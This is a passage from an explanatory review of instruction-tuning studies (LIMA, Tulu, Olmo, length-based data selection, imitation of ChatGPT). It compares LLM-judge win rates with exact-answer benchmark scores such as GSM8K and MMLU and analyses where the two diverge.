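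### A thousand chat examples or a thousand maths problems

Instruct only partly resembled the benchmarks, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues took training examples directly from a benchmark. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B, a base model Meta released in 2024, on LIMA and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set, then tested both on GSM8K's test set.

They did the same with SubQA, a set of multihop questions that require using one fact to find another. One asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model must identify Shirley Temple and then recall that she was Chief of Protocol. All the models trained for three epochs and answered zero-shot. GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging instructions from *LIMA*. All figures below are percentages.

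| Test | Accuracy, LIMA | Accuracy, task data | Judge prefers LIMA | Judge prefers task data | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.24 | 14.2 |
| Multihop questions | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 | 23 |

On GSM8K the model trained on mathematics solved about three times as many problems, but the judge almost never preferred it. The three verdicts for GSM8K add up to 98.84%, which leaves about 15 of the 1,319 questions unaccounted for. The paper by Raghavendra and colleagues does not explain the shortfall, and its page on Scale AI's website has no correction. The missing questions make little difference, because even if the mathematics model had won them all, its share would be only 1.4%.

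These percentages also put a lower limit on how often the judge chose a wrong answer over a right one. The mathematics model was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 46.5 − 14.7 = 31.8% of questions. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answer on all but at most 15.6%. So on at least 31.8 − 15.6 = 16.2% of questions, more than 200, it preferred an answer marked wrong to one marked right. This assumes that GPT-4o saw the same answers as the marking program. Some of the LIMA model's answers may also have contained the right number in a form the program could not read.

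An invented example shows how the two styles differ. Neither answer below came from a model. The question is: a baker makes 36 rolls in the morning and a third as many in the afternoon, then sells all but 10 of them for 2 dollars each; how much money does she take? A model tuned on chat examples might write:

The baker makes 36 rolls in the morning and a third more in the afternoon, which is 48, for a total of 84. She keeps 10 and sells the other 74 at 2 dollars each, so she takes **148 dollars**. She could earn a little extra by selling the last 10 at a discount.

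GSM8K's training answers, in the version that Raghavendra and colleagues used, are a string of small questions and answers, with the result after four hash signs. A model tuned on them might write:

> `How many rolls did she make in the afternoon? ** She made 36/3 = 12 rolls. How many rolls did she sell? ** She sold 36 + 12 - 10 = 38 rolls. How much money did she take? ** She took 38 * 2 = 76 dollars. #### 76`

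The chat-style answer misreads "a third as many" as "a third more", and everything after that is wrong. A marking program compares the two final answers, 148 and 76, with the known answer, 76, and gives the point to the second model. The judge, GPT-4o, isn't given the known answer and is told to choose the response that better meets the user's needs. The chat-style response is friendlier and easier to follow. GPT-4o could do this arithmetic, but its instructions didn't require it to.

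On the multihop questions, GPT-4o's preferences under the same instructions agreed with the accuracy scores. It preferred the model trained on SubQA on 57% of the questions and the LIMA model on 20%, so it did not favour LIMA's style on every task. One possible reason is that the SubQA training answers read more naturally than GSM8K's. They begin with a statement that the solution will go step by step and end with a sentence giving the final answer. A wrong name may also be easier for the judge to notice than a wrong step in a calculation. Raghavendra and colleagues did not test either explanation.

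The multihop result is also weaker evidence than the mathematics result. The test had only 100 questions, and the 15-point gap in accuracy barely exceeds the 14 points needed for statistical significance with so few. GPT-4o, which judged the comparison, also marked the answers for accuracy, because exact string matching would have rejected correct answers that were worded differently. It had an answer key only for the marking, so the two scores are distinct, but they are less independent than scores from a program and a judge.

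Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the paper treats the superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about saturation. Their objection applies to the paper's other experiments, which measure how accuracy grows with more data. It does not apply to the comparison here, where each model had 1,000 examples and only the kind of example differed.

### Choosing examples by length

The judge preferred LIMA in Jha's study and in the mathematics test, but LIMA lost in an experiment by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024). *Long Is More for Alignment* selected training data by length alone, taking the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. ChatGPT had given most of these 3.5 out of 5 when it rated the dataset for AlpaGasus, so hardly any were among the 1,000 best-rated examples.

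Zhao and colleagues tuned separate copies of Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B on the longest examples, the best-rated examples, LIMA and all of Alpaca. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 1,030 prompts from five prompt sets, judging each pair of answers in both orders, with ties allowed. It preferred the longest-example model to the LIMA model on 46.3% of prompts, preferred the LIMA model on 28.3%, and judged the rest ties. Counting ties as half a win, the longest-example model had a win rate of 59% with GPT-4 as judge and 60% with Google's PaLM 2.

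For exact answers, Zhao and colleagues used MMLU and three other tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. ARC has school science questions, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Winogrande tests whether it can work out what an ambiguous sentence refers to. The table gives their scores for Llama-2-7B in per cent, along with the longest-example model's win rate against each of the others, as judged by GPT-4.

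| Tuning data | ARC | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | Average | Win rate of longest 1,000 against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 46.6 | 39.0 | 73.7 | 53.1 | – |
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | 53.9 | 47.0 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 53.3 | 79 |
| Alpaca, best-rated 1,000 | 57.2 | 46.9 | 41.8 | 71.7 | 54.4 | 76 |
| Alpaca, longest 1,000 | 56.1 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 70.4 | 54.1 | – |
| LIMA | 56.4 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 71.8 | 55.9 | 59 |

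The longest-example model beat LIMA with both judges but scored lower on all four benchmarks. Most of the benchmark gaps are small, including 1.0 point on MMLU, just under the threshold, and 0.3 on ARC. Only the 4.3-point gap on TruthfulQA is close to a size that would rarely occur by chance.

GPT-4 preferred the longest examples to the best-rated ones by 68% to 16%, but the benchmark average is 0.3 points higher for the best-rated ones. The two scales are not comparable, but each result can be compared with its own margin of error. The 76% win rate on 1,030 prompts is far outside the 3-point margin around 50%, while the 0.3-point benchmark gap is indistinguishable from zero.

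Zhao and colleagues repeated the work with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B. On both, training on the best-rated examples again gave a slightly higher benchmark average than training on the longest, by 0.7 and 0.5 points, while GPT-4 again preferred answers from the models trained on the longest, with win rates of 76% and 74%. Against LIMA, the longest examples won on Mistral-7B but lost on Llama-2-13B, although the two datasets had identical benchmark averages on each model.

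The judge and the benchmarks did agree about the full Alpaca dataset. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on it lowered the MMLU score from 63.6% to 58.5%, and the model trained on the longest examples had a win rate of 85% against the model trained on the full dataset. Some of this may come from the training settings, since Zhao and colleagues trained on the full dataset for 3 epochs and on the small ones for 15, with different learning rates.

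ChatGPT was also asked to criticise and rewrite the 1,000 longest responses, keeping the content but improving the structure and detail. With Llama-2-7B, the rewritten set had a win rate of 71% against LIMA and outscored it on all four benchmarks, by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. Rewriting raised the set's average benchmark score from 54.1 to 56.4. More than half of that gain came from TruthfulQA, but the other three scores rose too. So a change meant mostly to improve presentation improved both measurements, although ChatGPT may also have corrected some errors.

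According to the paper's discussion, its models beat the baselines across tasks and evaluation methods. This is true of Llama-2-7B when trained on the rewritten examples, but not when trained on the plain longest examples, which led to lower benchmark scores than LIMA.

Zhao and colleagues left out two of the leaderboard's tests. They dropped GSM8K because every model did too badly for the scores to mean much, so their comparison includes no math problems that require worked solutions, where Raghavendra and colleagues found the widest gap. They dropped HellaSwag because some of its questions come from the same wikiHow articles as LIMA's training examples, and the LIMA model scored suspiciously well on it. Jha and colleagues had kept HellaSwag, but it was one of 34 benchmarks, so it can have helped LIMA only slightly.

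### Was it just length?

Answer length is unlikely to explain why judges preferred the longest-example model to the LIMA model. Their answers averaged 225 and 212 tokens respectively, even though LIMA's training responses were more than twice as long. The other two Alpaca models' answers averaged only 86 to 100 tokens, so Zhao and colleagues needed controls for length in those comparisons.

One test with Llama-2-7B prevented each model from ending its answer before the 150th token. Answers from the model trained on full Alpaca grew to about 200 tokens, as long as those from the model trained on the longest examples. Answers from the model trained on the best-rated examples grew to about 150. With GPT-4 as the judge, the longest-example model's win rate fell only from 79% to 74% against the full-Alpaca model, and from 76% to 67% against the best-rated-example model. But forcing a model to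 continue after it has finished is likely to produce padding, so this control handicaps the other two models.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a gentler control, using instructions to change answer length. They asked the full-Alpaca version of Mistral-7B to write several paragraphs, which brought its answers to 197 tokens, against 184 for the longest-example model. Separately, they asked the longest-example model to use as few words as possible, which reduced its answers to 158 tokens, against 143 for the best-rated model. The longest-example model still won, with win rates of 67% and 57%. Without the instructions, its win rates on the same base model had been 85% and 76%, so the control cut its margin above 50% by about half in the first comparison and three-quarters in the second. Asking for brevity may have made some answers worse as well as shorter, so length may not account for the whole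 drop. Even so, length bias probably explains a large part of the results, and their conclusion that it does not explain them seems too strong.

In a third check, they doubled the maximum answer length for their best Llama-2-7B model. Its answers became over a third longer on average, but its AlpacaEval win rate stayed at about 7.8%. This is weak evidence, because a higher limit only lengthens answers that had reached the old limit, and these may already have been rambling.

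Human raters gave better support for the longest-example model. Zhao and colleagues collected 425 verdicts on 100 prompts from people who were told to ignore length, and the model had a win rate of 71% against full Alpaca. They did not run the human study against LIMA or the best-rated examples, the two comparisons in which the judge and the benchmarks disagree.

The longest examples had less of an advantage on other judge-based tests. On MT-Bench, Llama-2-7B scored 3.96 when tuned on the longest examples and 3.95 when tuned on LIMA, while Mistral-7B scored 5.80 and 6.18. On AlpacaEval 2.0, both Llama-2-7B models lost to GPT-4 Turbo about 97% of the time, which makes them hard to tell apart. A dataset's rank can therefore depend on which judge-based test one uses, even without exact-answer benchmarks in the comparison.

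### LIMA on both sides

In Zhao's study, LIMA had the higher benchmark scores and the lower win rate, and on Llama-2-7B its benchmark average was 2.8 points above the base model's. Jha's study alone could suggest that LIMA gives a model an attractive style and little else, but Zhao's results do not fit that reading. Whether LIMA appears to improve style or substance depends on what it is compared with.

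The size of the benchmark gap seems to depend on how closely the training data resembles the test. When Raghavendra and colleagues trained on GSM8K problems and tested on GSM8K, the gap was 32 points. With Instruct, which resembled a few of the 34 benchmarks, it was two or three points. None of Zhao's datasets was designed around the tests, and their averages on Llama-2-7B span only 3.1 points, even with the rewritten examples included. Judge win rates do not follow this pattern. GPT-4 gave the longest examples a 76% win rate over the best-rated ones, although the two sets had nearly the same benchmark scores.

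A disagreement between the two scores can also mean different things in different studies. Jha's judge read open-ended answers to prompts such as LIMA's, while the benchmarks mostly tested multiple choice and short answers. Zhao's design has the same split. A model can be better at one and worse at the other, so neither study shows that the judge made a mistake. Raghavendra and colleagues had the judge and the marking program score answers to the same questions. Theirs is the only one of the three experiments in which a judge that prefers the less accurate model must have preferred some wrong answers to right ones.

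## What do the Tulu comparisons of many datasets show?

The studies by Jha, Raghavendra, Zhao and their colleagues each compared only a few datasets, always including LIMA, so the reversals might reflect something peculiar to LIMA. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tuned copies of one base model on twelve public datasets and two mixtures, then scored every copy on AlpacaEval and five exact-answer tests. None of these datasets is as small as LIMA, but they differ greatly in kind.

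The Allen Institute for AI has since published both judge win rates and exact-answer benchmark scores for its Tulu and Olmo models, most recently in late 2025.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

Every model started as LLaMA 13B and was trained for two epochs with the same settings. The Human mixture combines four human-written datasets. The Human+GPT mixture adds three datasets with responses from OpenAI's models. The LLaMA models tuned on Human+GPT are called Tulu.

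The table below includes five of the single datasets. FLAN V2 recasts older language-processing tasks as instructions, with very short responses. CoT contains worked reasoning, and Open Assistant contains volunteers' conversations. GPT4-Alpaca pairs Alpaca's prompts with GPT-4's answers, and ShareGPT contains chatbot conversations that users posted online. TydiQA, the one new test, consists of questions in 11 languages, each about a passage containing the answer, and is scored by word overlap with a reference answer. All figures are percentages, and the AlpacaEval column gives win rates against text-davinci-003.

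| Tuning data | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| FLAN V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
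| Human+GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Of the 14 tuned models, the one trained on FLAN V2 had the best MMLU score and the worst win rate. The model trained on Open Assistant showed nearly the opposite pattern, with a high win rate but an MMLU score only a point above the base model's. On GSM8K, it solved one more question out of 200 than the base model did.

FLAN V2 doesn't improve benchmark scores in general, since it raised the MMLU score but cut the HumanEval score from 28.6% to 16.8%. The MMLU gain also partly reflects the test's format. When the prompt includes five solved examples, the base model's score rises to 46.4%, and FLAN V2's advantage shrinks from 8.3 points to 4.8. A high win rate doesn't always come with weak benchmark scores, as ShareGPT had the highest win rate and was within 1.3 points of the best MMLU score.

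### How closely do the rankings agree?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two tests put models in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With n models, and d the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Wang and colleagues don't report rank correlations between the tests, but the published scores of the 14 tuned models are enough to compute them. The table shows the calculation for four models and the totals for all 14. Tied models each get the average of their ranks.

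| Tuning data | AlpacaEval rank | MMLU rank | d² | HumanEval rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 1 | 4.5 | 12.25 | 4 | 9 |
| Open Assistant | 3 | 12 | 81 | 5 | 4 |
| CoT | 11 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| FLAN V2 | 14 | 1 | 169 | 12 | 4 |
| Total, all 14 models | | | 454 | | 78.5 |

The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and MMLU is 0.00 (1 − (6 × 454)/2,730), compared with 0.83 for HumanEval and 0.32 for GSM8K. So a dataset's AlpacaEval win rate predicted its HumanEval rank well but did not predict its MMLU rank.

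Short responses in the training data may explain the link with HumanEval. Four of the datasets have responses averaging under 40 tokens, and they take four of the bottom five places on both AlpacaEval and HumanEval. A model that has learnt to answer in a few words will probably write poor programs and poor chat responses. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

These correlations are rough. With 14 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, using the usual approximation. The models also aren't independent, since the two mixtures contain most of the datasets they are ranked against. Without the mixtures, the correlations are −0.14 for MMLU, 0.16 for GSM8K and 0.85 for HumanEval.

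The MMLU result depends heavily on two datasets. FLAN V2 and Super-Natural Instructions, another collection of older tasks, contribute 269 of the 454 in the sum. Without them the correlation rises to 0.54, so the two tests agree moderately well about the other datasets. But the near-zero correlation also appears at another model size. The same 14 tunings of LLaMA 7B give a correlation of 0.02 for MMLU, though only 0.64 for HumanEval.

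The GSM8K figure is the least reliable. To save time, Wang and colleagues used a random 200 of the 1,319 test questions. With that sample, two models scoring near 15% must differ by about 7 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Nine of the 14 models scored between 8% and 20%, so much of their order is probably due to chance.

### Changing the base model instead

Wang and colleagues also varied the base model while keeping the data fixed to the Human+GPT mixture. The eight base models were Pythia 6.9B, OPT 6.7B, LLaMA at four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and LLaMA-2 at 7 and 13 billion. The table compares AlpacaEval's rank correlations in the two experiments, again computed from the published scores.

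| Test | 14 sets of tuning data, same base model | 8 base models, same tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| BBH | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| TydiQA | −0.74 | 0.90 |
| HumanEval | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Across base models, win rates and exact-answer scores mostly rise together. Tuned Pythia scored 34.8% on MMLU and 16.0% on GSM8K, with a win rate of 23.5%. LLaMA 7B scored 44.8% and 25.0%, with a win rate of 48.6%, and LLaMA-2 7B scored 49.2% and 37.0%, with a win rate of 57.3%.

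The contrast is sharpest on TydiQA. Better base models scored higher on both TydiQA and AlpacaEval, but the datasets that produced the highest win rates tended to produce the lowest TydiQA scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that models forgot other languages while training on mostly English data. The scoring method may also contribute, because a correct answer inside a long sentence overlaps less with a short reference.

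The overall pattern probably arises because a stronger base model improves nearly everything the tuned model does, while a dataset pushes it towards one kind of response. The gaps between these base models were also very large. AlpacaEval was less helpful for comparing the strongest base models. LLaMA-2 13B had a slightly higher win rate than LLaMA 65B (64.0% against 61.8%), although LLaMA 65B scored 6.9 points higher on MMLU.

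Models that differ in both training data and base model can have similar win rates but very different benchmark scores. LLaMA 7B tuned on ShareGPT had a win rate of 62.4%, about the same as the 61.8% of the 65-billion-parameter Tulu model. But it solved only 9.5% of the GSM8K questions, compared with 59.0% for the Tulu model.

Win rates and benchmarks don't always agree across base models either. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama-2 7B and Code Llama 7B, a version with extra pretraining on code, on the same new Tulu 2 mixture. Code Llama scored far higher on HumanEval, 68.9% against 36.9%, but its AlpacaEval win rate was lower, 58.0% against 73.9%, and its MMLU score was 6.7 points lower. A base model that is better at one task isn't necessarily better overall, and here AlpacaEval ranked the two models in the same order as MMLU, not HumanEval.

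Studies of small datasets usually compare different data on the same base model, which is where a win rate is least likely to match an exact-answer score. Even if a win rate correctly identifies the stronger of two base models, it may be a poor guide to which dataset made a model more accurate.

### Preferred or acceptable

In one comparison, Wang and colleagues could check a judge's preference against people's ratings of each individual answer. They recruited 18 researchers and students to assess responses to 332 instructions from prompt sets that AlpacaEval also uses. A response counted as acceptable only if it answered the request, had no significant errors and didn't repeat itself.

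With GPT-4 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter Tulu model had a higher win rate against text-davinci-003 (48.6%) than LLaMA 65B tuned on the Human mixture (43.4%). But people marked more of the larger model's responses as acceptable. The larger model also scored much higher on the exact-answer tests, with 60.4% on MMLU and 60.0% on GSM8K, against 44.8% and 25.0% for the smaller one.

The reversal could come from the difference in judges as well as from the use of pairwise preference, because GPT-4 decided the win rates and people rated whether answers were acceptable. The human raters never compared these two models directly. In the pairs they did compare, they preferred the 65-billion-parameter Tulu model both to its 7-billion version and to the model tuned on the Human mixture, as GPT-4's win rates would predict. The reversal suggests that a model can win more comparisons while giving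 fewer acceptable answers, but it doesn't show whether the human raters would have chosen the same model as GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues suggest that judge preferences partly reflect length and variety, since win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in a response.

### Removing one kind of data at a time

Comparing whole datasets doesn't show which part of the data matters, but the new mixture for Tulu 2 offers a clue. Ivison and colleagues added GPT-written data and cut back on FLAN and worked reasoning. On Llama-2 13B, the win rate rose from 67.7% to 78.9% and MMLU from 52.3% to 55.4%, but GSM8K fell from 53.0% to 46.0%. GSM8K scores also fell at 7 and 70 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to the loss of worked-reasoning examples, some of which came from GSM8K's own training set. The high GSM8K score that CoT produced in 2023 therefore came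 partly from in-domain data.

In a cleaner test, *Tulu 3* (2024) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 939,344 examples, then repeated the training with one kind of data removed. WildChat is a set of real users' conversations with GPT-4. The persona data are synthetic exercises in mathematics, coding and following precise instructions. MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems, and IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-controlled.

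| Data removed | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 |
| WildChat | 61.0 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 |
| Mathematics | 62.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 |
| Persona data | 62.4 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 |
| Safety data | 62.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 |

Removing WildChat cut the win rate by two-fifths and barely affected mathematics scores. Removing the mathematics data lowered the GSM8K score by 12.1 points and the MATH score by 8.0, but the win rate by only 0.4. Removing the persona data made the model much worse at following checkable instructions, yet its win rate rose slightly.

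Each removal also made the dataset smaller, but size alone could hardly explain such specific losses. The simplest explanation is that different parts of the mixture improve different scores. If so, a small dataset made only of conversations could produce a high win rate while barely changing mathematics scores, even if the judge works properly.

MMLU scores changed by no more than 1.1 points in any of these experiments. The instruction data may have had little effect on what the model knew, or the hundreds of thousands of remaining examples may have made up for the missing ones.

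The researchers also measured how much scores vary between training runs, which Jha and colleagues lacked the resources to do. Five 8-billion-parameter models trained with different random seeds averaged between 59.8 and 60.1 over the twelve tests, while three 70-billion-parameter models averaged between 70.0 and 72.6. A two-point difference in the average is therefore much larger than the variation between runs at the smaller size, but within that variation at the larger size. Scores on a single test may vary more than the average does.

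### Selecting examples from millions

Automatic selection is another way to vary the data while keeping the number of examples fixed. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 326,000 examples with each of several methods from the 5.8 million that the Tulu 2 mixture was drawn from. They tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection and ran the original version of AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003.

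One method keeps examples of middling perplexity under the base model. Another, called IFD, compares how well a model predicts a response with and without its prompt. A third, RDS+, selects training examples whose internal representations in the base model are similar to those of a set of sample questions. The researchers usually took these samples from the benchmarks' development or training data, but also tried prompts from Arena-Hard. SQuAD, also in the table, contains questions about supplied Wikipedia articles, and answers are scored by word overlap.

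| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | SQuAD | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced by source | 51.5 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 87.9 | 43.2 |
| Middling perplexity | 53.1 | 13.3 | 20.3 | 86.2 | 20.7 |
| IFD | 45.7 | 21.8 | 27.7 | 17.0 | 57.4 |
| RDS+, benchmark samples | 50.2 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 89.0 | 45.6 |
| RDS+, Arena-Hard prompts | 48.1 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 81.3 | 59.4 |
| Tulu 2's hand-made mixture | 50.0 | 22.7 | 33.1 | 86.9 | 54.4 |

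Selecting examples with middling perplexity gave the best MMLU score but a win rate of 20.7%, while selecting by IFD gave the worst MMLU score and the second-best win rate. The sources of the selected data help explain this. IFD favoured ShareGPT and the perplexity methods favoured FLAN, according to the paper's chart caption (the main text swaps the two datasets). ShareGPT had the highest win rate in 2023 and FLAN had the lowest.

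Over all 11 selections in this experiment, AlpacaEval's rank correlation is −0.45 with MMLU, 0.52 with GSM8K and 0.64 with HumanEval. With so few models, the negative correlation with MMLU is compatible with no relationship. But the order is similar to that in the 2023 data, with MMLU lowest and HumanEval highest. This time, the GSM8K scores come from the full test.

IFD's score of 17.0 on SQuAD may understate how often the model answered correctly. In pilot work, Ivison and colleagues noticed that models often gave the right answer in too many words when the prompt contained no examples, which lowered their scores. They added three examples to prevent this, but the IFD model may have stayed wordy. The MMLU gap doesn't depend on word overlap, so it is better evidence that the selections differ in more than style.

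The RDS+ results show that win rates and exact-answer scores need not conflict. When RDS+ selected data using benchmark samples, it beat balanced random selection by 2.4 points on AlpacaEval and 13.4 on GSM8K, but trailed by 1.3 points on MMLU. Using Arena-Hard prompts instead worked almost as well on average, and the researchers concluded that a good set of sample prompts leads to data that generalise to unseen tasks.

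Their experiment with the newer Tulu 3 data, which tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 939,000 examples, is less encouraging. Selecting data to suit Arena-Hard's demanding chat prompts instead of benchmark samples raised the judge's win rate from 80.2% to 84.5%, but lowered MMLU from 62.5% to 57.0% and SQuAD from 90.2% to 66.3%. GSM8K rose by a point. These results come from a single training run.

### After preference optimisation

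Preference optimisation should raise win rates, but it is less obvious whether it also raises scores on exact-answer benchmarks. The table shows how many points each score changed when developers applied DPO after instruction tuning. Tulu 2 uses the original AlpacaEval, while Tulu 3 and *Olmo 3* (2025) use the length-controlled second version, so their win-rate gains aren't comparable with Tulu 2's.

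| Model | AlpacaEval | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | +11.2 | +0.3 | −3.0 | +0.5 | – |
| Tulu 2 13B | +10.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +3.5 | – |
| Tulu 2 70B | +8.5 | +0.5 | −2.4 | −1.5 | – |
| Tulu 3 8B | +21.1 | +2.8 | −1.0 | +8.1 | +10.5 |
| Tulu 3 70B | +23.3 | +4.4 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +8.6 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | +21.5 | +2.0 | +18.3 | – | +14.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | +27.5 | +2.9 | +13.1 | – | +12.2 |

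In 2023, DPO raised Tulu 2's win rates substantially but barely changed its MMLU scores. The models' responses also became 15 to 40% longer. TydiQA scores fell by 1.9, 13.5 and 17.8 points at the three model sizes, which Ivison and colleagues attributed to the mostly English training data. Their results support the view that preference optimisation changes presentation more than ability.

The later models don't fit that view, because DPO raised their mathematics scores considerably as well as their win rates. One reason may be that developers had begun to choose preference data with benchmarks in mind. *Tulu 3* tried many mixtures and kept those with the best average over a suite of mostly exact-answer tests. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers labeled pairs without a judge by taking the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter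 model.

MMLU seems less sensitive to the choice of preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five existing preference datasets on a small Olmo 2 model, where DPO changed the MMLU score by −0.5 to +1.2 points.

The two measurements diverged again in the final training stage of Olmo 3, which used reinforcement learning. In this method the model tries a task and receives a reward, here mostly from programs that check mathematics, code or explicit instructions. For the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 23.3% to 57.9%, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 69.7% to 59.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores moved in the same directions, but its win rate fell much less.

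*Olmo 3* also varied the data for this stage. When the developers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model only for following checkable instructions, its IFEval score rose but its win rate fell. When they added chat responses graded by a judge to the mixture, IFEval scores were similar and the win rate stayed high. The Instruct models' training data also included judged chat responses, but this did not prevent the ten-point fall at 32 billion parameters.

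## Do both scores keep rising as the dataset grows?

Judge scores for general chat usually rise quickly over the first thousand or so examples and slowly after that. Exact-answer scores depend more on what the added examples contain. These scores tend to keep rising when the added examples resemble the test, and otherwise they often stay flat or fall.

### Copying ChatGPT

In 2023 many developers hoped that open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using GPT-2 and LLaMA at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They varied the training data from 0.3 million tokens, less than LIMA's 750,000, to 150 million. Most of the examples came from ShareGPT.

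Crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Because this figure includes ties, it doesn't show that people preferred the model. Their ratings and GPT-4's both soon levelled off as the dataset grew.

Scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the factual question-answering test Natural Questions stayed flat or fell below the base model's. The crowd workers could not notice the lack of progress in coding, because the researchers had removed coding prompts, which they judged too hard for the workers to check.

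A much smaller dataset did raise the Natural Questions score. Gudibande and colleagues took ten questions from the test's validation set and had ChatGPT write roughly 6,000 similar ones, each with an answer of a few words. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 synthetic factual questions | 22 | 27 |

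Both the fall and the rise probably reflect format as well as knowledge. The test counts only exact matches, so the wordiness that can lower SQuAD scores would lower scores here too, while the 6,000 terse examples taught the answer format that the test requires. The flat MMLU scores are better evidence that the conversations added little knowledge.

Some of ChatGPT's habits took a lot of data to copy. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% agreement between two answers from ChatGPT itself. An authoritative tone took less data. GPT-4 detected it in 57% of the base model's answers and in 99% after training on 20 million tokens. Even 20 million tokens is over 25 times as much text as LIMA contains. So tuning may mainly change style, but a thousand examples may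 not be enough to reproduce a particular style in full.

Larger base models improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores, as they did in the Tulu comparisons. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that tuning helps a model extract what it knows. They based the claim about pretraining on benchmark scores rather than human preferences.

### Varying chat and mathematics separately

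In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tuned some copies of LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations and others on worked solutions to GSM8K's training questions. They measured both kinds of score at five sizes of each dataset, from 1/256 of the data to all of it. The GSM8K columns show accuracy in per cent, and the MT-Bench columns show GPT-4's grades out of ten.

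| Maths examples | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 33B | Chat examples | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 12.7 | 29.2 | 336 | 4.00 | 2.30 |
| 1,720 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 1,344 | 5.11 | 5.99 |
| 6,883 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 5,378 | 5.61 | 6.17 |
| 27,535 | 43.4 | 56.1 | 21,515 | 5.85 | 6.66 |
| 110,142 | 49.1 | 57.9 | 86,060 | 5.88 | 6.63 |

According to the paper's abstract, general abilities plateau after roughly a thousand examples. "Plateau" is a little strong, since the MT-Bench grade rose by another 0.6 to 0.9 points at the three model sizes tested. Still, the 7-billion-parameter model made 59% of its total MT-Bench gain between 336 and 1,344 chat examples, compared with only 28% of its total GSM8K gain between 430 and 1,720 maths examples.

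With the 33-billion-parameter model, the mathematics score levelled off too. Going from 6,883 examples to 110,142 added 3.3 points, less than the 3.8 needed for significance. The larger model may need fewer examples. The extra examples may also have added little new material, because all 110,142 are different solutions to the same 7,500 questions.

The steep rise at the start may partly reflect how long the models trained. Each trained for three epochs, so smaller datasets also meant fewer updates to the weights. Dong and colleagues give the batch size (the number of examples per update) as 16 in one place and 128 in another. If 128 is correct, the models trained on 336 examples received only about eight updates, which might explain why the largest of them had the lowest MT-Bench grade. LIMA trained for many more epochs, so a poor result from 336 examples here doesn't show that 336 are too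 few.

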